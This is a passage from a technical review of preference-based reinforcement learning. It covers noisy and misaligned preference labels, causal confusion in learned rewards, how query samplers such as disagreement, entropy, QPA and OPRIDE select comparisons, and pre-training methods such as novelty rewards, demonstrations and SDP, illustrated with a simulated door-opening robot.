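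Pan and colleagues used an automatic tool that flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the labels in five common datasets as suspicious. Some of the flagged labels may reflect difficult choices rather than errors. The tool flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 6% of UltraFeedback, and Shen and colleagues had found that HH-RLHF contains many more pairs of similar answers.

Pan and colleagues reversed labels in three of the cleaner datasets and found that ordinary training gave larger squared errors than every method they tested for handling noisy labels. They also trained a language model policy with rewards from an ordinary reward model and from one trained without suspicious labels. The policy scored lower on three safety tests with the ordinary rewards (0.73, 0.22 and 0.66) than with the filtered ones (0.75, 0.27 and 0.68).

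### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

A reward model can rank nearly every test pair correctly and still train a bad policy. Tien, He and colleagues showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using simulated tasks that included reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They mixed different amounts of random action into an expert's behaviour, then labelled every pair of episodes by true reward. The largest dataset for each task had 52,326 error-free labels.

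| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Hardly any training episodes contained such fast spinning. At high enough speeds, even this small weight gave spinning a higher predicted reward than reaching the target, so the policy learned to spin.

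The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all the training episodes, the spoon approached from the front, and the reward model had learned to favour a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. On each of the three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy above the expert, so the fault was in the reward, not in the policy's ability to maximise it.

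Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, in which the model relies on a feature that accompanies preferred behaviour but is not the reason for the preference. Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy.

Random label errors made the problem worse. In one set of tests, the Stochastic teacher mislabeled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Policies trained with it still did far worse than those trained with the Oracle, although the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high. Adding more labels at the same error rate appeared to reduce performance further.

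This seems to contradict the idea that random errors average out. To help explain it, Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure the distance between each learned reward and the true reward on the feeding task. On the states in the labelled data, the reward learned from the Stochastic teacher was closer to the true reward than the one learned from the Oracle (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that policies visited during training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Errors can average out on the labelled states while the reward becomes less reliable elsewhere.

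More recent work has found similar confusion in other settings:

- Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, the reward model can fit the labels perfectly by colour and later favour a small red box. When they swapped the colours in a simulated test, adding a stated reason to each label made the reward model more accurate.
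- *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports a test with lists of five foods, four from one category and one from another. The reward model learned to pick the odd one out when the four came from a single category, such as fruit. It often did no better than chance when that category changed, probably because it had learned to choose whatever was not a fruit.
- *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem with the length and style of chatbot answers.

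Early clips on the door task could easily cause this kind of confusion. When the gripper is near the handle, the arm is usually extended and the hand is at a certain height, so the labels alone may not show which feature matters. If no clip contains an open door, the predicted reward for an open door is also a guess. None of these experiments tests that case, but it has the same structure.

### How the policy spreads the errors

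In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before the first query. A first round of 64 queries on the door task covers at most 1,280 of those steps. After training on the answers, the reward model assigns a reward to every step in the replay buffer. It extrapolates most of these rewards from a few clips, so an error about hovering affects the reward for every stored step that looks like hovering.

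Relabelling also removes errors, because old experience gets better rewards when the reward model improves. On Quadruped, with 1,400 queries, relabelling clearly improved PEBBLE's performance. But relabelling replaces only the reward model's predictions. The teacher's answers stay in the dataset, and the reward model trains on them again in every round.

The agent next updates its value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves this estimate towards

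$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \bar V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\bar V$ is its estimated value and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, set to 0.99 in B-Pref. The estimate for one state therefore depends on the estimate for the next, and a reward error spreads backwards through the states that lead to it. If the policy reliably reaches a state with an error of $\delta$ in 50 steps, the error changes the value of the starting state by $0.99^{50}\delta$, or about $0.61\delta$.

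Errors that recur are worse because they add up. A gripper can hover at the handle for hundreds of steps, and an excess reward of $\delta$ at every step adds up to as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma) = 100\delta$. If the predicted reward for hovering is 0.05 too high at each step, the estimated value of hovering can be too high by 5. B-Pref limits the predicted reward for each step to between −1 and 1, so this excess is larger than any reward for one step of real progress.

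The policy then favours actions with high estimated values, including some whose estimates are too high (a later method called STAR addresses this problem). The agent hovers more often and stores more hovering clips, and the query sampler draws the next pairs from the stored clips.

Frequent hovering can also correct the error, because it gives the teacher more chances to compare hovering with something better. An open door earns far more reward per step, so the Oracle prefers it the first time the two are compared. A misaligned preference for hovering is therefore more likely to delay learning than to prevent it. But the correction depends on the agent opening the door far enough, and often enough, for the sampler to select those clips.

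Collecting new labels did not solve the problem for Tien and colleagues. In a preliminary test, they repeatedly sampled ten episodes from the latest policy, labelled them against one another and against the old episodes, and trained the reward model and policy further. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy was still poor.

An agent can also perform well even when its learned reward is faulty. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and used them to train new agents from scratch. In a simple environment with two rooms, the original agents had spent most of their time in one room, and a single reward network sometimes gave spuriously high rewards in the other. As a result, many new agents did much worse than the originals. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new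 agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same whether the reward came from one network or five.

### A two-round example

An invented example shows how an early label can persist. The agent can flail away from the door, hover at the handle, or pull the door clumsily by its edge. At first, it flails in 70% of clips, hovers in 25% and pulls in 5%. The reward model stores one number $R$ for each behaviour, starting at zero.

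In each round, the reward model takes one gradient step of size 0.2 on the sum of the losses for all labels so far. The share of each behaviour then becomes proportional to its starting share times $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is its reward. Behaviours with a high reward become more common, but a behaviour that was rare at the start remains hard to produce.

The teacher answers ten queries in round one. It prefers hovering to flailing six times, pulling to flailing three times, and hovering to pulling once. All predicted probabilities are 0.5, so each label adds 0.1 to the winner and subtracts 0.1 from the loser. The agent now hovers in 84% of clips.

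In round two, seven of the ten new queries compare two hovering clips, which changes nothing in this simple model. The teacher prefers hovering to flailing in two more. The last query compares hovering with pulling, and the table shows the result for each possible answer.

| Stage | Flailing: reward, share | Hovering: reward, share | Pulling: reward, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 70% | 0, 25% | 0, 5% |
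| After round one | −0.9, 10% | 0.7, 84% | 0.2, 6% |
| After round two, if the teacher prefers hovering | −1.3, 2% | 1.1, 95% | 0.2, 3% |
| After round two, if the teacher prefers pulling | −1.3, 3% | 0.9, 91% | 0.4, 6% |

The label that marks hovering as better than pulling does little harm in round one, but it stays in the dataset and becomes misaligned once the agent hovers in most clips.

Hovering stays about 0.5 ahead of pulling even after a better answer in round two favours pulling, partly because hovering also gains from its wins over flailing. If the model trained on these 20 labels until it stopped improving, the two conflicting answers would cancel, and hovering and pulling would tie. Pulling would need more answers in its favour to get ahead, but only one new query in ten compares it with hovering.

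### Whether early labels matter more

Early labels make up a large share of the data only briefly. On the door task, the first 64 labels are the whole dataset in the first round and half of it in the second. By the end of a 2,500-query budget, they make up 2.6% of it. Their direct effect on the reward model should fade, but their effect on the agent's behaviour, and therefore on later queries, could last longer.

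In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested how the timing of queries affects learning by comparing three schedules with the same total number of queries. The uniform schedule had the same number in every session, while the other two started with twice as many or half as many. Neither alternative brought a large gain in most environments, and the uniform schedule was generally more effective.

The size of the change differed between tasks. With a uniform schedule, the walking tasks had ten sessions, so the first batch held 10% of the labels. The alternative schedules changed this to about 20% or 5%. The manipulation tasks had 200 sessions, so the first batch held only about 1% of the labels even after doubling.

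The result is reasonable evidence that moderate changes in timing matter little when the teacher is an Oracle, but much weaker evidence about wrong early labels, because the schedules changed the number of early labels, not their quality. Extra early labels might teach the agent to reach the handle sooner but also make it more likely to hover there, and these effects could cancel. Separating them would require giving different agents the same number of wrong labels at different stages of training.

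Early clips can also be valuable because they show poor behaviour. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long an agent trained between rounds of queries while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. When the original agents trained longer between rounds, they earned higher returns, but new agents trained from scratch on the resulting rewards did worse.

McKinney and colleagues think the clips explain the difference. Agents with more training produced mostly high-return clips, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the stages between bad and good running. As a result, it guided agents poorly when they were just starting to train. The effect did not clearly appear in their simpler environments.

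The Skip teacher, which skips queries about poor clips, helped on Quadruped in B-Pref, but in Tien and colleagues' experiments it led to far worse policies than the Oracle did. One possible reason is that they trained on a fixed dataset, where discarding every pair with two low returns left the reward model with less information about failure. In B-Pref, the moving threshold still let the teacher compare poor clips early in training.

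HalfCheetah is also an easier case than door opening. Its reward depends mainly on forward speed, so even among slow runs, the better one usually has the higher return. Early clips from the door task would give the reward model similar coverage of poor behaviour, but their ranking would be less reliable.

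## How the query sampler is misled

The query sampler chooses which of the agent's clips the teacher compares, so it can limit the damage from early labels or add to it. When 1% of segments show an open door, a round of 64 random pairs contains about 1.3 comparisons of a success with a failure. A sampler that first draws 640 random pairs and keeps the 64 with the highest scores has about 13 such pairs to choose from. It would keep all 13 with a good scoring rule, but with a bad one it would keep none and do worse than random selection.

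### Four sampling rules

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared four basic rules. Uniform sampling draws the required number of pairs at random. The other three draw a larger random batch and select from it.

Disagreement sampling uses an ensemble, usually three reward networks that start from different random weights. For each candidate pair, network $i$ predicts a probability $P_i$ that the teacher prefers segment A. The score is the variance of the predictions:

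$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(P_i - \bar P\right)^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks and $\bar P$ is their average prediction. The sampler sends the pairs with the highest scores to the teacher.

Entropy sampling needs only one prediction per pair and favours those near 0.5:

$$H = -P\log P - (1-P)\log(1-P)$$

Coverage sampling selects pairs by their states and ignores the predictions. It joins the states of a pair's two segments into one list of numbers (780 for two 10-step segments of the door task) and treats that list as a point in space. It then picks pairs one at a time to keep every candidate close to at least one chosen pair. Lee and colleagues also tested hybrids that shortlist pairs by disagreement or entropy and then make the final choice by coverage.

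Disagreement and entropy can rank the same pair very differently. If two clips of a hovering gripper are almost identical, every network predicts about the same reward for both and so gives a preference probability near 0.5. The entropy is then near its maximum, but the disagreement is close to zero.

### Why disagreement favours close calls

Mu, Luan and colleagues (*S-EPOA*, 2024) give a theoretical reason to distrust disagreement sampling. They assume that every network estimates each segment's return correctly on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. According to their Proposition 1, disagreement then grows as the true returns of the two segments get closer.

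A linear approximation shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in return, and let network $i$ predict a difference of $\Delta + e_i$, where the error $e_i$ has variance $s^2$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a probability through the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the error is small,

$$P_i = \sigma(\Delta + e_i) \approx P + P(1-P)\,e_i, \qquad P = \sigma(\Delta)$$

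The variance across the ensemble is therefore

$$D \approx \left[P(1-P)\right]^2 s^2$$

The logistic curve is steepest at a difference of zero, so an error of a given size changes the probability most when the returns are equal.

| Difference in return | $P$ | $P(1-P)$ | Disagreement at zero difference, as a multiple of the value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.6 |
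| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 200 |

Larger errors weaken the contrast. If the error in the predicted difference has a standard deviation of 1, numerical integration gives ratios of about 2.8 and 43 instead of 5.7 and 200. Mu and colleagues used a different approximation, replacing the logistic curve with a normal one, and got the same ordering.

Mu and colleagues also counted close calls in practice. Their scripted teacher guesses at random if the returns of the two whole episodes differ by less than 30% of the agent's recent average. On four simulated running and walking tasks, this teacher could tell apart only 24% to 36% of the pairs that disagreement sampling selected. It guessed on the rest, so roughly a third of all labels were wrong. With their own sampler, the teacher could tell apart 29% to 48% of pairs. Most of the selected pairs were therefore close calls, but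 they give no figure for random pairs, so we can't tell how much disagreement sampling contributed to that.

### When the networks share an error

The assumptions behind Proposition 1 are unlikely to hold early in training. For example, errors differ in size because the networks' predictions can differ more on a clip unlike any in the labelled data. By the formula above, a pair with a difference of 2 scores as high as a tie if its error is 2.4 times as large. At a difference of 4, the error must be 14 times as large. Disagreement sampling can therefore select the first open door if the networks' predictions for it differ enough.

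Errors within a network are not independent either. If the errors for the two segments have variance $v$ each and correlation $\rho$, the error in their difference has variance

$$s^2 = 2v(1-\rho)$$

As two clips become identical, $\rho$ approaches 1 and the disagreement vanishes. Mu and colleagues conclude that disagreement sampling selects similar behaviours, and give a pair from Quadruped as an example. But the proposition only supports a preference for similar returns, and two quite different failures can have the same return.

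The assumption that matters most for misaligned labels is that the networks are right on average. All the networks in an ensemble learn from the same teacher. If its labels give them a common error $b$, the disagreement becomes

$$D \approx \left[P_b(1-P_b)\right]^2 s^2, \qquad P_b = \sigma(\Delta + b)$$

An error shared by all the networks adds nothing to the variance. If early labels lead every network to predict that hovering beats a clumsy pull by about 4, the disagreement for that pair is 1/200 of what it would be for a tie with the same $s^2$, so the sampler will almost never select it.

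The sampler is therefore more likely to query pairs affected by random errors and less likely to query pairs affected by shared bias. The claim about bias is an inference from the formula, and the sampling experiments in B-Pref, S-EPOA and the later studies below do not test it. An invented example with four candidate pairs shows how this would work. Each prediction is the probability that the teacher prefers the first clip.

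| Candidate pair | Three networks' predictions | Disagreement | Entropy of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering and nearly identical hovering | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| Two different failures with similar returns | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.060 | 0.69 |
| Hovering and a clumsy pull, after early labels favoured hovering | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.17 |
| Hovering and the first open door | 0.20, 0.65, 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.67 |

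Disagreement sampling ranks the open door first because the networks extrapolate to it in different ways. But they could also extrapolate in the same way. If every network has learned to reward a gripper close to the handle's starting position, all three may rate hovering higher than the open door, and the most useful pair drops to the bottom of the ranking because they agree on it.

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to label. The classical algorithm in *Activized Learning* (2011) keeps a set of candidate classifiers and requests a label only where they disagree. This is safe as long as the set contains the correct classifier. But if the algorithm discards every candidate that contradicts a label, a single wrong label can remove the correct one. The remaining candidates may then agree on a wrong answer, in which case the algorithm never requests another label there.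 Researchers have extended the method to noisy labels.

*Semi-supervised Active Regression* (2021) describes a similar failure that starts from an unrepresentative set of labelled points. Uncertainty sampling keeps choosing points near the first decision boundary, where labels do not help improve the classifier, so it never finds the best one. This failure comes from which points are labelled rather than from wrong labels, so it is only an analogy for misaligned preferences.

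Repeating a query would not always help, because a biased teacher gives the same answer again. The damage is greatest where a new comparison would produce a different answer, as with hovering and a wide-open door.

Some samplers do return to confident predictions. *UBP2* (2026) scores each pair by the average predicted preference for the first segment plus the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions. In the example above, hovering against the clumsy pull would score 0.97, the highest of the four, but only 0.05 with the clips in the opposite order.

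### Ties and guesses

Lee and colleagues' B-Pref results seem to contradict the case against querying close calls. On Quadruped, PEBBLE agents performed better with disagreement or entropy sampling than with uniform or coverage sampling. With the Equal teacher and a budget of 2,000 queries, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other two methods, yet the agents earned higher returns. Lee and colleagues think uncertain pairs give the reward model more information.

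Comparisons between near-equal segments are probably more helpful when the teacher may answer "equal" than when it has to guess. Suppose two failed segments have the same return, and three networks put the probability that the first is preferred at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A tie label produces gradient factors of −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Training then raises the margin in the first network and lowers it in the third, so both move towards the correct value of zero. If the teacher has to guess and picks the first segment, the factors are −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2, and the margin rises in all three networks, which pushes them all towards the same false preference.

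The Equal teacher in B-Pref can declare a tie, whereas Mu and colleagues' teacher has to guess. This could explain why close calls look harmful in their study and useful in B-Pref. But the threshold for a close call also differs between the studies, at 30% of the average return in Mu and colleagues' test above and 10% in B-Pref.

Letting the teacher declare a tie does not correct misaligned labels. In the earlier example, hovering beat the clumsy pull by 5 points. If the agent's average return is 900 per episode, the Equal teacher declares a tie only when the returns differ by less than 1.8, so it gives hovering a full-strength label.

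Coverage sampling did not improve on uniform sampling in B-Pref, and it took longer to run. By contrast, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports a large benefit from diversity on Drawer Open, though with only three runs per sampling method. A vision-language model acted as the teacher and ranked small groups of observations. The runs reached 80%, 100% and 100% success when each group covered different stages of the task, compared with 0%, 65% and 15% when groups were drawn uniformly.

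The results may conflict because the methods produce different kinds of diversity. Coverage sampling in B-Pref makes the chosen pairs differ from one another, but the two segments within a pair can still be alike. The groups on Drawer Open put different stages of the task in the same question, which only works once the replay buffer contains several stages.

Recent evidence suggests that uncertainty sampling helps slightly. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot with two teachers, one that preferred speed and one that preferred low effort. They compared uniform sampling with an entropy sampler that chose from ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. Entropy sampling was consistently but only slightly better for both teachers.

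Segment length had a larger effect. With 300 queries per teacher, agents trained on segments of 1 or 35 steps learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps. Agents trained on 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving.

LEMUR draws all its queries from clips that the agent collected while exploring before the first label, a period of 100,000 steps on this task. The teacher therefore never sees what the agent learned to do later. This may matter little for running, because exploration already produces clips at different speeds. On the door task, the teacher would never see an open door unless the agent had happened to open it while exploring.

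### Queries about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that many queries concern behaviour the agent no longer produces. They use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between the queries and the current policy, which can occur even when the labels are correct.

Hu and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with a point moving across a square. The agent starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, moving up to one unit along each axis per step. The ground-truth reward is minus the distance to the goal. They trained PEBBLE agents with only eight queries, one per round, each comparing two 5-step segments. The first query was random for every agent. After that, one version used uniform sampling, one used disagreement sampling, and one chose from recently collected segments.

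Uniform and disagreement sampling typically selected segments outside the area that the current policy visited. The agent that compared recent segments learned much faster. Its learned reward differed from the ground-truth reward but penalised detours more strictly.

Hu and colleagues found the same mismatch on three simulated walking and running tasks. They measured how likely the current policy was to produce the actions in the queried segments, and this likelihood was low for PEBBLE. Restricting queries to recent segments raised both the likelihood and the return. This is good evidence that recent queries help on these tasks, although the restriction may also change other properties of the pairs, such as how much the two segments differ.

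They support the idea with a bound on the error in the agent's value estimates:

$$\text{value error} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average error of the learned reward on the states and actions the current policy visits, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ is the error from fitting the value function. The bound does not include reward errors on states and actions the policy never visits.

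Their method, QPA, makes three changes:

- The sampler draws random pairs from a small buffer of recent episodes. The buffer holds ten episodes on most tasks, 30 on Drawer Open and Door Unlock, and 60 on Door Open. Their settings list 100 episodes for PEBBLE's query buffer, so the change on Door Open is modest.
- Half of the experience used to update the value function and policy comes from the recent buffer, and the other half from the full replay buffer. Hu and colleagues call this hybrid experience replay. It gives more weight to the states that the teacher has recently judged.
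- The reward model trains on 20 shorter pairs cut from each labelled pair. This also makes 20 copies of any wrong label.

In tests that added these changes one at a time, recent queries helped on their own, but the full result required combining them with hybrid replay. The shorter pairs helped in most cases.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether to draw some queries from older experience in search of high rewards. They drew 20% or 50% of queries from the full replay buffer and the rest from the recent one. Performance declined on the walking and running tasks. They argue that older experience yields high-reward segments only by chance, so these queries waste labels that could have guided the current policy.

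The next table gives average returns for the walking and running tasks and success rates for the manipulation tasks, with standard deviations. An Oracle teacher answered the queries.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 ± 149 | 404 ± 100 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 |
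| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 |

QPA more than doubled the return on these two locomotion tasks. Its gains on manipulation tasks were only 5 to 7 percentage points, far too small to be convincing with five runs and such large variation.

On Door Open, PEBBLE's unrounded mean and standard deviation, 79.6 and 39.8, match four runs at 99.5% and one at zero. QPA's mean of 84.4% is too high for any of its five runs to have ended at zero. Recent queries may therefore have kept one agent from getting stuck, but a difference of one run could easily be chance.

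### When every recent attempt fails

Recent clips of a running robot nearly always differ in speed, but an agent that never opens the door produces only clips of failure. In the door-opening task, whether recent queries help depends on whether the agent has ever opened the door.

Suppose the agent opens the door once by luck, in episode 100, and the door stays at its target for the last quarter of that episode. On this task, Hu and colleagues made a round of 30 queries every 5,000 steps, or ten episodes. If the recent buffer holds $N$ episodes, each round contains about $15/N$ pairs that compare this success with a failure, and the episode stays in the buffer for $N/10$ rounds. The expected total is therefore 1.5 pairs for any buffer size. With a buffer of ten episodes, they all come in one round, while a buffer of 60 spreads them over six.

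If the sampler draws from the agent's whole history, the first round contains only about 0.15 such pairs on average. The expected total by episode $n$ is about $1.5\ln(n/100)$, which reaches 1.5 after about 270 episodes and 3.5 by episode 1,000, when the budget of 3,000 queries runs out. The full history eventually provides more comparisons with the lucky success, but a small recent buffer provides them while they can still change the early policy.

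If no attempt has ever succeeded, queries drawn from recent episodes cannot compare a success with a failure, and they may make the pairs more alike. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 episodes and found that a smaller buffer did not always improve performance much, possibly because its segments resembled one another. Their bound doesn't help here either, because it concerns the value of the agent's current behavior. An agent that always hovers could estimate the value of hovering perfectly and still be wrong about the value of opening the door.

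QPA leaves the search for new behaviour to the learning algorithm, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Performance fell when Hu and colleagues removed this reward. Two later methods try to increase the variety of the clips:

- *PB²* (2025) trains a group of deliberately different policies and draws queries from the recent episodes of each. The clips are still recent, but they no longer come from a single failing policy.
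- *SENIOR* (2025) gives the agent a bonus for visiting states that are common in the preference data but rare in its recent experience. The preference data reflect early labels, so misaligned labels could also misdirect this exploration.

Using recent queries also doesn't change the standard by which the teacher judges clips. On a simulated running task, Hu and colleagues found that the scripted teacher preferred a clip of a robot lying down to one of a robot standing still, because the hand-written reward counted only forward speed and the robot lying down was still moving forward slightly. A person would normally choose the standing robot. The agents trained on scripted labels often moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over, whereas those trained on the researchers' labels ran more naturally.

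### Seeking information about the best policy

Disagreement sampling looks for pairs that would improve the reward model, even if the improvement would not change what the agent should do. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, select queries that are informative about the best policy instead. They train several reward networks and then a value function $V_i$ for each. The sampler chooses the two segments, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that maximise

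$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\right)-\left(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|$$

Rearranged, the score is the difference between the gaps that the two value functions predict between the segments. If value function $i$ predicts that the first segment is 3 points ahead and value function $j$ predicts that it is 2 points behind, the score is 5.

The score contains no logistic function, so it does not favour pairs with similar values just because the probability curve is steepest there. But it can lead the sampler to select a pair for which the answer is already clear. If the two value functions predict gaps of 4 and 8, the score is 4, although both gaps imply that the teacher will almost certainly prefer the first segment. Gaps of −0.5 and 0.5 score only 1, although they imply opposite answers. A bias that shifts both gaps equally cancels out, so this sampler cannot detect it either.

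Yang and colleagues tested the sampler on seven Meta-World tasks with ten queries per task. Averaged over the tasks, the normalised return was 58 with random queries, 57 with disagreement sampling and 83 with OPRIDE. On peg insertion, the returns were 14, 10 and 79, respectively. Disagreement sampling beat random queries on only three of the seven tasks. All three versions trained the policy in the same way and differed only in how they chose queries.

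These agents learned from fixed datasets. About 5% of the data came from scripted policies with added perturbations, so the sampler could probably find some competent behaviour. An agent that collects its own experience may have no competent behaviour in its replay buffer early in training.

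## Giving the teacher better behaviour to compare at the start

A query sampler can only choose from clips the agent has produced. If every clip shows an arm waving in empty air, no sampling rule will find a useful pair. Several methods therefore change what the agent does before the first query, or how it gathers experience in the first rounds.

### Rewarding novelty

Lee and colleagues argue that an untrained agent covers few states and moves incoherently, so people find its first queries hard to judge. In PEBBLE, they first train the agent to reach unfamiliar states, with the reward

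$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s_t$ in the replay buffer. The agent's reward is higher the further it gets from states it has already visited, which spreads its experience more evenly over the states it can reach. On the door task, these 10,000 pre-training steps amount to 20 episodes.

Lee and colleagues tested pre-training on Quadruped agents, with 1,400 queries and ten runs per version. Agents with both pre-training and relabelling learned faster and finished with higher returns than agents with relabelling alone, though the results are shown only as learning curves, without final scores. Adding pre-training to their version of Christiano and colleagues' method also helped on two of three walking and running tasks. In such tasks, varied movement nearly always includes some forward movement, so a more varied set of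 clips also contains better ones.

The same does not hold for a door, because the novelty reward for moving a given distance from stored states is the same in every direction. Suppose the gripper reaches an empty corner 0.3 units from the nearest stored states, and in another attempt nudges the door into a state 0.05 units from a stored one. Reaching the corner earns about −1.2 and the nudge −3.0, although only the nudge is progress. The reward for the corner falls as the buffer fills with similar states, but 20 episodes may not be enough for the agent to turn to the door.

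A later experiment shows how little of an agent's varied behaviour may be useful. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, trained simulated robots with a similar nearest-neighbour reward and a second reward for behaviours that differ from one another. A program checked whether each segment showed one of a few useful behaviours, such as hopping forward. When they drew segments at random, 15% of those from a four-legged robot and 2% of those from a robot named Hopper showed a useful behaviour. At 2%, about 4% of random pairs would compare a useful behaviour with a useless one. These figures cover the whole of training, so the share at the start may have been even lower.

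Other methods use pre-training for different purposes. S-EPOA learns varied skills so that its queries are easier to tell apart. RIME, a method for unreliable labels, uses the novelty reward to give its reward model a warm start.

### Starting from demonstrations

A person who can do the task can demonstrate it to the agent. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained an agent to imitate an expert player's recorded games before the first query. The teacher then compared clips of 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) from games the agent played on its own. After that, training followed the usual loop, but the expert's games stayed in the replay buffer and the agent kept learning to imitate them.

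On the door task, this could greatly change the first round of queries. If imitation alone let the agent open the door in 30% of attempts, and the door stayed at its target for the second half of each successful attempt, 15% of segments would show success. About a quarter of random pairs would then compare a success with a failure. When only 1% of segments show success, 2% of pairs do.

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 preference labels, mostly from a scripted teacher. Demonstrations helped greatly in four of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from preferences alone. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations did better with about 1,100 labels than agents without them with all 6,800. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single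 game, was enough for a significant improvement.

The program also used the demonstrations to produce labels automatically. It paired each clip from the agent's first games with a random clip of the expert and marked the expert's as better, so 500 queries to the teacher yielded another 1,000 labels without more work from the teacher. These labels helped in the three games where exploration is hardest. They hurt in Breakout because the demonstrators never sent the ball behind the wall of bricks, which is the best strategy. The automatic labels are misaligned when the expert's clip is the less useful one.

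The main drawback of demonstrations is that they require an expert. Lee and colleagues avoided them because they are hard to obtain. Poor demonstrations can also do harm. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly, agents did worse with demonstrations than without them.

Starting from demonstrations also did not protect the agents from misaligned labels later. When people replaced the scripted teacher, they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. They probably meant to encourage exploration, but the learned reward led the agent to get stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Human labels gave clearly worse results than scripted ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

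### Treating early failures as worthless

Bad behaviour is much cheaper to collect than good behaviour. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train the reward model before the teacher answers anything. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), has four steps:

1. Record 50,000 steps of random actions and label each one with the lowest reward the environment can give, such as zero.
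2. Train the reward model to predict this label for every step by minimising the mean squared error.
3. Put the same steps into the replay buffer, then let the agent act and train for another 5,000 to 20,000 steps, which changes its policy.
4. Start the queries, drawing segments only from the behaviour that followed the random phase.

After step 2, the model predicts nearly the same reward for any two clips of flailing, so it gives each a probability of about 0.5 of being preferred. An untrained network might start with a strong and arbitrary preference between them, and the teacher would have to use labels to correct it. But SDP does not change the teacher's answers, so if the teacher prefers hovering to a clumsy pull, that label still moves the rewards in the wrong direction.

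Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-based methods on nine simulated tasks. SDP significantly improved final performance or average performance over training in 23 of the 36 comparisons. Chance alone would produce at most about four such results. The methods without SDP also had access to the random data, so the gain did not come from extra experience alone. Improvement was more common in locomotion and balancing (12 of 16 comparisons) than in manipulation (11 of 20).

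The table shows final success rates on the manipulation tasks when they added SDP to PEBBLE, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% ± 14 | 66% ± 21 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 42% ± 34 | 80% ± 16 |
| Door Lock | 500 | 38% ± 30 | 80% ± 8 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 4% ± 7 | 36% ± 25 |
| Window Open | 200 | 34% ± 37 | 54% ± 26 |

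SDP never made performance significantly worse, but a significance test with five runs could miss a sizeable loss. On Door Lock, success fell from 62% to 40% when SDP was added to RUNE, a variant of PEBBLE that rewards the agent for reaching states where the reward networks disagree.

Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people, 12 of whom had a background in AI or machine learning. Seven people used 40 preferences to teach an agent to swing up a pendulum, and twelve used 48 to teach one to balance a pole on a cart (three did both). Each participant trained one agent with SDP and one with PEBBLE. On both tasks, SDP was significantly better in final performance or average performance over training.

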